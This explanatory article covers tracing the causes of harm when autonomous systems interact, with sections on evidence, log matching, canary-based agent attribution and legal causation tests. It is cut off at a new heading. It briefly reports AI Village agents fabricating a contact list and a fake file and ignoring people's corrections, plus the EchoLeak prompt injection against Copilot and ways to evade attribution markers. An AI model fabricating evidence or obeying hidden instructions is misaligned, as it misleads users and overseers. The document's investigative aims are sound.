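# Tracing the causes of harm when autonomous systems interact, and why the law rarely requires it

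## How harm arises between autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include trading algorithms, driverless cars, power-grid controls and the newer software agents built on language models. These systems increasingly act on systems run by others, and this occasionally causes harm that no single party's records explain. Tracing the causes requires gathering evidence from several parties and working out which of their systems caused the harm. Most laws do not require this, only that each party provide information about its own system.

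In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work of developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose lab wanted a copy, followed the prices for more than a week and described them in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post archived by the AI Incident Database. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

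The product of the two numbers is about 1.268, so each daily round raised both prices by roughly 27%, and they doubled about every three days. At that rate, a copy that began at $135 would pass $23 million in 51 days. The higher price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's copy dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, presumably because a person had noticed.

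Both programs did what their owners had set them to do. Against a rival with a fixed price, profnath's rule settles 0.17% below that price and bordeebook's settles 27% above it. Prices keep rising only when the two rules respond to each other, because the product of their multipliers exceeds 1. Had profnath undercut by 22%, the same loop would have pushed both prices down. Slightly undercutting a rival makes obvious commercial sense. The 27% mark-up is odder, but Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in.

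That part is a guess because Eisen saw only the public prices, never either program. The multipliers look well supported. Applying them in turn to the first recorded price gives a figure within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw at the end of the following day. The multipliers were derived from prices like these, though, so the pattern's continuation for another week is better evidence.

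An *operator* is the person or organisation that runs an autonomous system and answers for its use; the Amazon case had two. An *interaction harm* is a harm that depends on how two or more systems acted on one another. The harm in the Amazon case was mild, as Eisen mentions no buyer. Explaining an interaction harm requires a *cross-system causal account*, which covers the conduct of every system involved, whoever runs it, and the links between the systems. A log kept by bordeebook alone would have shown a program correctly charging 1.270589 times a competitor's price.

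Eisen could put the two halves together because the link between the programs was a number on a public web page, which is unusual. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Quebec AI institute Mila, points out that when AI systems from different companies interact, no company sees the whole exchange and each reports only from its own logs, so the interaction appears in nobody's report. Testing each system alone doesn't rule out harm from their interaction either. Nugteren cites an experiment in which two language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined and in under 3% when they worked separately. The experimenters were modelling a person who deliberately splits a harmful job between models, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

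### Four patterns

Sometimes an error passes from one agent to the next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an example from mid-2025. Several AI agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Sonnet created an empty file with a convincing name in the shared file system, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching, while people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. An investigator with the full record can trace this kind of error back to where it started, and doing so is often worthwhile.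 Reid and colleagues cite measurements by Barrak on a line of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic) in which a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure and the later agents corrected few of the errors that reached them.

A feedback loop need not contain an error. Besides the Amazon prices, examples of feedback loops include the 2010 Flash Crash on the US stock market. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) adds German fuel-pricing algorithms that pushed prices up by reacting to one another. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical loop in which each shopping agent gets its user the best deal on offer. An energy retailer trims its price, and many customers' agents switch to it at once. The retailer responds to the surge by charging more, so the agents all leave for the next cheapest retailer, which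 soon does the same.

Agents can also overuse a shared resource even though each one's own use seems harmless. If several agents draw on one daily pool of credits for an online service and none has a reason to hold back, the pool can run out well before it resets. Every task then stalls, including those of agents that used very little. The same behaviour can overload a shared transmission line. The evidence so far comes mostly from simulation. In the GovSim experiments of Piatti and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues describe, groups of language models shared a fishery or a pasture and in most rounds depleted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

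The last pattern is a message that sender and receiver read differently, and for this one there is a large and well-documented case. On 28 August 2023 the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control shut itself down. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) sets out the sequence:

- An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted the plan to its own format and added extra waypoints.
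- The UK software then searched the converted plan for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It accepted only waypoints that also appeared in the airline's original plan, and it rejected two candidates on that ground.
- The next candidate was DVL, which in the converted plan stood for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained a DVL, but that one was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
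- The software now had a flight that left UK airspace long before entering it. It disconnected itself so as not to send bad data to controllers. The backup system received the same plan and did the same thing. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 or so in a busy period. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the Civil Aviation Authority's panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody had sent an invalid message, but NATS, the company that runs the service, found that the software's manufacturer had inadvertently left out logic that would have handled this plan. The failure therefore came from both an interaction between systems and an ordinary defect. Companies that connect their agents face the same risk on a smaller scale, since a field labelled "deadline"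 can mean different things to each side even when both use the same form.

### What happened, what caused it, and who should answer

People who ask what caused an accident may want to know which system did what and when, which of those events made a difference to the harm, or who should answer for it, for example by paying or by changing how they work. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

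The sequence of events between the two Amazon sellers is clear. The price spiraled because bordeebook's multiplier raised it, profnath's program kept following it up, and neither program had a price ceiling. Identifying these causes does not settle who was at fault, which depends on whether sellers have a duty to cap automatic prices. If they have no such duty, both sellers caused the spiral without doing anything wrong.

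*AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing failures in groups of AI agents, also separates causation from culpability. It treats an agent that breached no duty as not culpable, even if that agent's action was a cause. Its tests also show the opposite mistake, which is to overlook an agent that had a duty. They used a line of agents that solve mathematics problems, in which one agent may get an answer wrong and another, the aggregator, has a declared duty that would have prevented the bad outcome if met. Both are causes, but in almost every incident, a method that names a single culprit picked the agent that erred and dropped the aggregator.

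Reid and colleagues use *attribution* to mean tracing an outcome to the agents and people behind it, and they list three ways it can fail. The record may have gaps, the decisive step may be hard to pick out even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable, which they call *diffuse causation*. Better logs help with the first two problems, but with diffuse causation the most anyone can do is attribute the harm to the whole set of agents. They treat finding the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acted as a separate problem. Solving that problem still does not settle who should bear the loss. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a collection of case studies of agent failures, describes responsibility spreading across owners, users and designers once agents start to trigger one another.

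Institutions need to know different things about an incident. Safety investigators want to establish the sequence of events and the causes, and they deliberately avoid assigning blame so that people talk more freely. NATS told its interviewees that its inquiry "focused on the incident, not on them as individuals". NATS was investigating itself, however, which is a reason for caution about its description of the failure as extremely difficult to predict. A court has to decide who is liable, and it needs the sequence and the causes only as far as the claim against a particular defendant requires. Regulators usually ask a firm what its own system did and whether the firm met its obligations. According to Nugteren, the incident-reporting provisions of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, are based on the assumption that an incident can be attributed to specific systems and providers.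 Insurers care about who pays and how large the losses could be. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that AIG and two other insurers are looking to exclude AI liabilities that arise from systemic risks.

One body can address several of these questions if it treats them separately. The terms of reference for the Civil Aviation Authority's panel listed the cause of the 2023 failure and the allocation of financial risk under separate headings, and the panel answered them in separate chapters.

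### How far an investigator can reach

How much anyone can find out about how a harm arose depends on who had authority over the systems. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact. They wrote the scheme for agents based on language models and do not claim it extends further, but it is based on who governs whom, a question that also arises for pricing programs and flight-plan software.

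Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent, as Sage does in the AI Village. An investigator can in principle find out what each agent did, what messages the agents exchanged, and who is responsible for each agent. The problems that arise are mostly in how the organisation manages records and accounts. The information may be scattered across the agents' separate working records, or several agents may share an account, so that nobody can tell whose instructions a given action carried out. The organisation can fix both problems without anyone else's permission, but even good logs do not remove the problem of diffuse causation.

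*Federated governance* means that several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, which they may agree among themselves or accept from a platform such as Amazon's marketplace. Each organisation's records cover only its own operations. To join them, Reid and colleagues say, the shared rules must provide a common way of identifying agents, a log that no participant can alter unnoticed, and records that each participant signs cryptographically. A signature proves that the participant vouched for the record, but not that the recorded action happened. Air traffic control has long worked under common rules of this general kind, which largely explains why the panel could follow one flight plan from the airline through Eurocontrol to the UK. The weakness in 2023 was inside a single organisation. The failed software's log entry showed that a problem had occurred and when, but did not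 identify the flight plan, and NATS needed six hours to restore automatic processing.

In *open environments*, no shared rules bind the agents, and an investigator may be unable to establish whose agent did the damage. Nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents, so an agent can misbehave and come back under a new name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent whose responsible vendor turned out to be OpenAI. Hugging Face could see the harmful traffic, but the traffic included no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to step in. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations met. Both were large firms that were actively investigating.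 If the other party has not noticed the harm, or would prefer not to, a victim has only its own side of the record.

Operators do not always know which tier they are in. A company that builds a help-desk agent for human customers governs every agent in the system until a customer sends their own agent. In consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues found that by mid-2026 firms rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, but consumers' agents were already starting to use services built for people. When this happens, part of the evidence is held by an outside party who never agreed to keep it.

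## Securing and joining the records of separate operators

To explain an interaction harm, an investigator first needs one record of what happened, and usually has to assemble it from several partial ones. The work has six steps:

1. Freeze the systems and their logs before anyone alters them or they expire.
2. List who holds which records.
3. Link each agent to its operator.
4. Put all the events on one timeline.
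5. Match each message that one system sent to a message that another received.
6. Mark the gaps that remain.

In practice the steps overlap, but the first can't wait for the others because some evidence disappears almost at once, often before anyone knows who else was involved.

### Freezing the evidence

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence about an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the chips that run the model goes first, because the next request may overwrite it. The context goes next. It is all the text the model received for one request, including its standing instructions and any documents the system looked up, and it usually disappears when the request ends unless someone logs it. Network traffic and calls to outside tools survive only if someone was capturing them at the time. Request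 logs last longer, if the operator kept any. Document stores and agents' saved memories also last, but they keep changing, so a copy shows only what they contained when someone made it. The model itself and its training data are the most stable.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise first collecting the accessible evidence that will disappear soonest, even if other evidence might be more useful. They also note that this short-lived evidence often exists only if someone set up recording before the incident, while the company that developed the model holds most of the durable evidence. The party that first notices the harm may therefore have neither kind of evidence.

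Switching off a system to freeze it can erase its memory, so it is better to copy the logs, settings and document stores first, and to note the time, who made each copy and who has handled it since. The investigator should also compute a *hash* of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Anyone can later recompute the hash to check that the copy hasn't changed.

Model providers sometimes update or retire a model without notice, so an investigator may examine a different system from the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an output to the exact model version, settings and stored documents behind it. Replay, which *AUDITA* uses to check its causal labels, also requires the right version. Even the right version may behave differently the second time, because language models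 usually have some randomness built in.

An operator can freeze only its own systems and has to ask everyone else to preserve theirs. It should ask early, because there is no standard way to request evidence from model providers. The EU AI Act helps a little by requiring providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities before altering those systems in ways that could affect a later inquiry.

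### Who holds what, and what they should keep

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the second step with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, the document store and the record of tool calls. The model provider has the model and its training data. A regulator has only the harmful outputs and whatever the other two hand over. The provider traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples, which neither the firm nor the regulator could have done alone.

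This case has one agent. When two operators' agents interact, each may have its own model provider, tool suppliers and hosting company, so the list of record holders grows quickly. A useful list shows who holds each kind of record for every system and when that record will expire.

Only records that people kept beforehand can be listed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping three kinds of information about agents built on language models. They distinguish what belongs in the incident report from more sensitive material that developers and deployers should keep available for investigators.

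| Kind of information | In the incident report | Available to investigators on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are relevant and not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and model or component identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, and non-sensitive settings such as random seeds | Details of training, evaluation and safeguards, a log of changes for each version, and, for severe incidents, secure access to the system itself |
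| Tools | What each tool was, its version, what it let the agent do, and what access it required | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The activity logs include the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This reasoning can show how a model interpreted an instruction, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match how the model reached its output.

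Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what investigators cannot determine without such records. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. From public information, the researchers could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations call for different fixes, but distinguishing them would require the activity logs and reasoning traces, which Microsoft had not published.

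Retention periods are another obstacle. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers log everything for an initial period, which they can extend if an investigation needs it. The paper also suggests longer storage from the start for agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts.

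The same reasoning seems to apply to any session in which an agent deals with another operator's agent. The shortest retention period then limits the whole inquiry. If one operator keeps its logs for two years and the other for 30 days, an investigator looking into a harm discovered after six weeks will have only the first operator's logs.

Keeping fuller records increases the risk to privacy, because complete logs contain a great deal of personal information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even after the data's owners had replaced the names or pooled the records. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents, and that organisations have no dedicated secure channel for sharing detailed incident data with each other.

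*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) notes that the EU AI Act's requirement for automatic logging applies to listed high-risk uses from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028. The requirement is quite general and does not specify which records would settle a given claim about what an agent did.

### Linking an agent to its operator

Even good logs may not identify a responsible person. Within a single organisation, Reid and colleagues attribute this to shared accounts, agents that serve several people without logging whose task they are doing, and agents whose identity was never tied to an accountable owner. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the problem grows when agents delegate to one another. Every call carries valid credentials and passes every check, but nobody has preserved the chain back to the task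 that a human authorised. Such a call is harder to spot than one without credentials because it looks legitimate.

When an incident involves separate organisations, their evidence may never be brought together. In the Hugging Face case of July 2026, Hugging Face held the traces of the intrusion and OpenAI held the records of the evaluation behind it. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

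*Who Owns This Agent?* offers a way to connect the two sides when nobody registered the agent beforehand. It relies on the fact that many operators rent their language model from a vendor, which logs each request against an account. The method has four steps:

- An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker (a *canary*) in something the agent will read. In a support chat this could be a made-up reference code.
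- It notes when the agent read the marker and sets a narrow time window around that moment, with some allowance for delays and clock errors.
- It sends the marker and the window to the model vendors, which search the sessions that were active then.
- A vendor that finds matches ranks them. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the result to investigators.

If the operator isn't trying to hide, a code works very well. In the tests, searches recovered every code planted in a conversation or in a server response during hacking exercises. Codes planted in web pages were recovered less reliably, because some agents first use a language model to extract the useful text, and this sometimes removed the code.

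An operator who does want to hide can have every incoming text rewritten, which destroys exact codes. For this case, the researchers drew up a list of properties the content could have, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout, then secretly picked five and worked them into the content in place of exact codes. The vendor counts a match if a trained classifier finds at least three of the five in conversations, or at least four in web pages and hacking exercises. The last column below shows the results when an adversary knew the full list, but not which five were picked, and rewrote every listed property it found.

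| Setting | Marked material found | Unmarked material wrongly matched | Marked material found after targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If a vendor is running 10,000 conversations during the time window, an error rate of 1.5% produces about 150 matches unrelated to the incident. A stricter version with nine properties cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 conversations, but found only 79% of the marked ones. Either way, someone must check the matches. The figures come from synthetic conversations, stored web pages and practice challenges rather than a vendor's real logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

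The method fails entirely when the operator runs the model on its own machines, or when investigators can't get the agent to read a marker. It also conflicts with blocking a harmful agent immediately, since a blocked agent reads no markers. For incidents that are already over, investigators may not need to plant one. Any long enough piece of text can serve as a marker if it is unique within the time window, so a victim who kept the exact words the agent read could ask a vendor to search for them, provided the vendor still had the logs.

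### Putting events on one timeline

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for agents, lists inconsistent clocks as one technical difficulty in describing incidents in which several systems run in parallel. A small disagreement between clocks is harmless when events are far apart. The Amazon booksellers' programs took hours to react to each other, so a clock that was a few seconds off would not have obscured the order of events. The same error could obscure it when systems react faster.

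Suppose two companies run battery systems on the same stretch of power grid, and both systems disconnect just after 14:00. Company A's log records its disconnection at 120 milliseconds past the hour, and company B's log records its own at 180. Each clock may be fast or slow by up to 50 milliseconds, so A's system disconnected between 70 and 170 milliseconds past the hour, and B's between 130 and 230. These ranges overlap, so A may have disconnected first by as much as 160 milliseconds, or B by as much as 40.

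Two logs can generally establish the order of two events only if the recorded times differ by more than the sum of their possible errors, which here is 100 milliseconds. The order may determine which system was the cause. If A's system disconnected first, the disturbance may have set off B's, but if B's disconnected first, A's disconnection can't have caused it and B's may have set off A's. When the logs can't settle the order, each company could honestly maintain that the other's system started it.

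Messages between the two systems can narrow the range, because no message arrives before its sender sends it. Say the systems exchanged a routine status check just before the trouble:

| Event | Milliseconds past 14:00 | Whose clock |
|---|---|---|
| A sends the status check | 20 | A |
| B receives it | 50 | B |
| B replies | 60 | B |
| A receives the reply | 70 | A |

B's clock can be at most 30 milliseconds ahead of A's, because otherwise B would have received the check before A sent it. It can be at most 10 milliseconds behind, because otherwise A would have received the reply before B sent it. B disconnected at 180 on its own clock, which is between 150 and 190 on A's. A disconnected at 120, so it disconnected first, by 30 to 70 milliseconds.

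The calculation assumes that neither clock jumped between the status check and the disconnections, and that the logged times are when the messages were sent and received, not when a program wrote the log entries. The second assumption is worth checking with whoever built the logging. If the systems never exchanged messages, the investigator is left with the original 100 milliseconds. Regulators limit clock errors in finance for this reason, but operators of software agents often have no shared standard.

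### Matching messages and marking the gaps

Zhao and colleagues use an invented case to show what matching involves. A firm states that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The firm's policy requires a permission for every such email with an attachment, and an authorisation server issues that permission after a person approves it. Three separate programs keep records: the agent, the authorisation server, and the mail gateway that all outgoing email passes through.

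For one email, all three records agree. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 for a particular recipient and attachment, and four seconds later the gateway delivered an attachment with the same hash to the same recipient. For a second email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's log contains no permission. That one email contradicts the claim, provided the server's log is complete. For a third email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues' verdict for this email is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

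These records are all held by one firm. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of shared records, considers agents from different firms, such as a purchasing agent that discusses a substitute part with a supplier. It points out that both firms' logs may contain the relevant events without giving either firm the evidence to verify how those events are connected. The buyer's log might show an offer and the supplier's an acceptance, with nothing to prove that the supplier accepted that version of the offer. The firms can solve much of this problem by both recording the same identifier with each message, or a hash of the message, because identical messages have identical hashes.

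Some messages will appear in only one log. If a message appears only in the sender's log, it may have been lost on the way, the receiver may have failed to log it or deleted the entry, or the sender may have made it up. According to *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), an investigator needs an explicit receipt signed by the receiver to settle a dispute over receipt. Evidence that the message entered a log or travelled over the network is not enough. Without a receipt, the investigator should leave the entry unmatched and note who should have the missing entry, why it is missing and which conclusions depend on it.

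Joining the records can make it much easier to find the agent responsible for a harm. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, compared two ways of doing this in simulated business tasks. Using only the ordinary protocol logs scored 29.7% on a measure that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. Using evidence that linked what each agent received to what it then did scored 95.5%. However, the researchers had planted a culprit in every harmful task, so the result provides little evidence about harms in which every agent behaved reasonably.

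### What signatures and hash chains add

When an investigator joins logs from several companies, one of them may have edited its log. A digital signature helps because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, but anyone can check it. It ties a record to whoever controls the key and reveals any later change. A hash chain protects the sequence of records. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol for communication between agents in which each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the value stored in the next one.

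An operator that controls the log and the key could still alter an entry and rewrite everything after it, producing a chain with no breaks. The usual remedy is to give an outsider the latest hash at regular intervals. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does this by publishing hashes on a blockchain, with disputes between organisations in mind. A rewritten log would not match the hashes already published.

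In *A2A-ForensicTrace*, Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026) built a more complete version for Agent2Agent, a common protocol through which agents exchange tasks and results. Their software preserves selected events, works out the links between them (such as which request used which capability), hashes the events and links, and signs the whole record. In 120 of 240 runs, they planted an irregularity, such as an agent using a capability missing from its published profile. The software detected all 120 irregularities and raised no false alarms in the other 120 runs.

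That is encouraging, but the test was easy. All the agents ran on a single computer, and the researchers wrote both the irregularities and the rules for finding them. They did not systematically alter records after signing to see whether the software would detect the changes. They also left out clock synchronisation between agents.

Even a perfect signature protects a record only after signing. Alshammari and colleagues state that a signature can't show that the recorded events took place, that the log includes every relevant event, or who was responsible.

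To catch false and missing entries, Zhao and colleagues compare the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write, kept at a point every relevant action has to pass through, such as the mail gateway. The comparison has to run in both directions, because a delivery missing from the agent's log reveals an omission, while a log entry with no matching delivery may be made up. This still can't rule out an action that bypassed both records.

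A complete, signed log of messages also doesn't rule out influence that never took the form of a message. The Amazon sellers' programs only read each other's public prices, so such a log would have been empty. In the AI Village, agents picked up a false belief from a file in a shared folder. An investigator therefore also has to preserve shared sources, such as web pages, price feeds and files, and find out what each system read from them. The tool records that Ezell and colleagues want operators to keep would cover part of this, because they include the information each tool returned to the agent.

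### A shared audit infrastructure

All this is much easier if the operators prepare for it together. Reid and colleagues want organisations under common rules to have shared identities, a tamper-evident log and signed records, which together they call a *federated audit infrastructure*. Each organisation keeps the segment of the log covering what its agents did in its own systems, so no central body has to record everything. Investigators join the segments when something goes wrong.

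The identity system must link each agent to a person or organisation that any other participant can verify. In their advice on agents within one organisation, Reid and colleagues also recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier. Otherwise, a log may show that one of 50 identical purchasing agents placed an order, but not which one. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already discusses a trusted log for agents that serve several parties inside one organisation, and Reid and colleagues think the idea extends to several organisations.

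They would also require participants to tell one another about incidents, since a failure that starts in one company may surface in another. Shared monitoring would look for patterns across all the agents that no participant could see in its own records, such as many agents switching suppliers at the same moment.

Reid and colleagues list the components of their proposal but do not report a trial of it. One obstacle is that the large software vendors may adopt incompatible identity systems, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. The scheme also needs rules that every participant has accepted. Amazon could impose such rules on the sellers in its marketplace. If it required each seller to log the prices its program read as well as those it set, the two sellers' records of the book-price spiral would fit together without an outside biologist's help. The operator of an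 agent that arrives from the open internet has agreed to no such rules, so the investigator must again place markers and ask vendors to search.

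## Deciding which systems' actions were causes

A joined record shows what each system did and when, but not which actions caused the harm. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for deciding that. The tests mostly give the same answer when one system fails on its own, but their answers start to differ when several systems act at once, so it helps to try them all on one invented example.

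Three companies, A, B and C, charge electric lorries at sites that share a power line. An automatic controller at each site sets how much power to draw, without data on what the other two are drawing. A safety switch disconnects the line, or *trips* it, when the total load goes above 100 megawatts (MW). One evening all three controllers draw power at the same time and the line trips.

### The but-for test

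Under the *but-for test*, an event is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test in Anglo-American law on crimes and civil wrongs.

Suppose controllers A, B and C each drew 40 MW, or 120 MW in all. Without A's load, the total would have been 80 MW and the line would have stayed up. The same is true for B and C, so all three are causes, as a harm can have any number of them.

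Suppose each controller drew 60 MW, or 180 MW in all. Without A, the other two would still have drawn 120 MW and tripped the line. The same is true of B and C, so none of the three counts as a cause, even though their charging was the only load on the line. This is *overdetermination*, in which more causes are present than the harm needs, so removing any one would not prevent it.

Courts don't accept that result. According to the encyclopedia, they impose liability when there are three factors and any two would have been enough to cause the harm. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, describe such cases as "not rare" and cite a 1990 German decision about votes and a 1904 New York decision about pollution.

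Describing the harm in more detail lets A pass the but-for test, because without A there would still have been a trip, but not one at 180 MW. Almost anything else would pass too. If someone at site B had switched on a two-kilowatt kettle, the harm would be a trip at 180.002 MW, and the kettle would count as a cause. Wright and Puppe object that this method is circular, because the investigator has to decide what contributed before knowing which details to include in the description.

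Another way to save the test is to apply it to the three loads together. If all three had been absent, there would have been no trip, so the group passes. But a group of these three controllers and a fourth on a different line would also pass. The test therefore needs a way to exclude the fourth controller, and the two tests below each have one.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré set out the idea behind the *NESS test* in a treatise of 1959. Richard Wright developed it in 1985 and gave it its name, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. For A in the 60 MW case, the test goes like this:

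1. List the conditions that actually existed. A, B and C were each drawing 60 MW, the line was in service, and the switch was set to trip above 100 MW.
2. Pick a set from the list that was enough for the harm. A's load, B's load, the live line and the switch setting will do, because the two loads come to 120 MW.
3. Take A's load out of the set. B's 60 MW can't trip the line alone, so the set needed A, and A is a cause.

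B and C pass the test by the same steps, each paired with one of the others. A controller on a different line never passes, because removing it never makes a sufficient set insufficient. At 40 MW, the only sufficient set contains all three loads, so the test gives the same answer as the but-for test.

Wright and Puppe argue that leaving C out of the set in the second step doesn't assume that C was switched off, or anything else about it. The investigator still has to check that C did nothing to stop A and B from tripping the line. If C had been feeding 60 MW from its batteries into the line, for instance, A and B wouldn't have overloaded it.

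Unequal loads are harder. Suppose only two sites were charging, with A drawing 120 MW and B drawing 60, and only A's load was enough on its own to reach the limit. Wright and Puppe wrote their paper together but disagree about such cases. Wright considers B a cause, because A was drawing *at least* 60 MW, and a set of conditions containing "at least 60 MW from A" needs B's load to reach the limit. On this view, it can't matter physically which source supplied which part of the total. Puppe rejects this loose description of A's load, and without it B is not a cause. According to the encyclopedia, courts always hold the large contributor liable but are inconsistent about the small one.

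### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a mathematical definition of cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), and this section describes that *modified* version.

The investigator first builds a model from variables and equations. The variables here are the three loads, *A*, *B* and *C*, and the outcome *T*, which is 1 if the line trips and 0 if it doesn't. The only equation is that *T* = 1 if *A* + *B* + *C* > 100, and *T* = 0 otherwise. To work out what would have happened under different conditions, the investigator changes the value of one variable and recalculates whatever depends on it.

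An event, or a group of events, is then a cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

- The events happened, and so did the harm.
- With different values for those events, the harm would not have happened. In checking this, the investigator may hold any other variables fixed at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the group meets the other two conditions.

When the loads are 40 MW each, each one meets all three conditions by itself. At 60 MW each, changing *A* to zero leaves 120 MW on the line, which still trips, and holding *B* and *C* fixed makes no difference, so A alone is not a cause. Changing both *A* and *B* to zero leaves 60 MW and prevents the trip. Neither change would prevent it alone, so A and B together are a cause, as are A and C, and B and C. All three loads together are not a cause, because a pair is enough. For the same reason, a pair plus the controller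 on the other line is not a cause.

Each controller is therefore *part of a cause*. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in this sense. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each controller would itself be a cause, because those versions let the investigator set other variables to values they never had, for example by switching C off. The newer version has the advantage of distinguishing the 40 MW case, where any one company could have prevented the trip, from the 60 MW case, where no single company could.

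Halpern doubts that anyone could prove that this is the right definition, but different approaches converge, which is some reassurance. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, found conditions under which a definition inspired by NESS agrees with the Halpern-Pearl one, and these conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered. *AUDITA*, which grades agents by the modified definition, includes a similar result for incidents in which an additional action can never prevent the harm.

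Being able to hold things fixed matters most when systems react to one another. Suppose only A and B are charging, at 60 MW each. B has more lorries waiting, and its controller monitors A's load and is programmed to draw 120 MW whenever A is idle. A now fails the but-for test, because without A's load B would have tripped the line alone. Under the modified definition, the investigator can hold B at the 60 MW it actually drew. Without A, the total is then 60 MW, too little to trip the line, so A is a cause. A also passes the NESS test, because its load and B's made up a sufficient set that needed both. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains that whether a different set would have been sufficient without A is irrelevant to that test.

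Calling A a cause fits what physically overloaded the line, but Halpern discusses a puzzle with the same structure in which the answer looks wrong. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If the investigator holds the poison fixed, the antidote is a cause of survival, although without it there would have been no poison. Halpern avoids this result by disallowing comparisons with a situation much less normal than the real one. Applied to the charging sites, this would rule out a world in which A is idle and B draws only 60 MW, because B's program never does that. A would then no longer be a cause. The answer depends on whether the investigator takes B's program as given, and that program is arguably what most needs investigating.

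### Degrees of responsibility and shares of the loss

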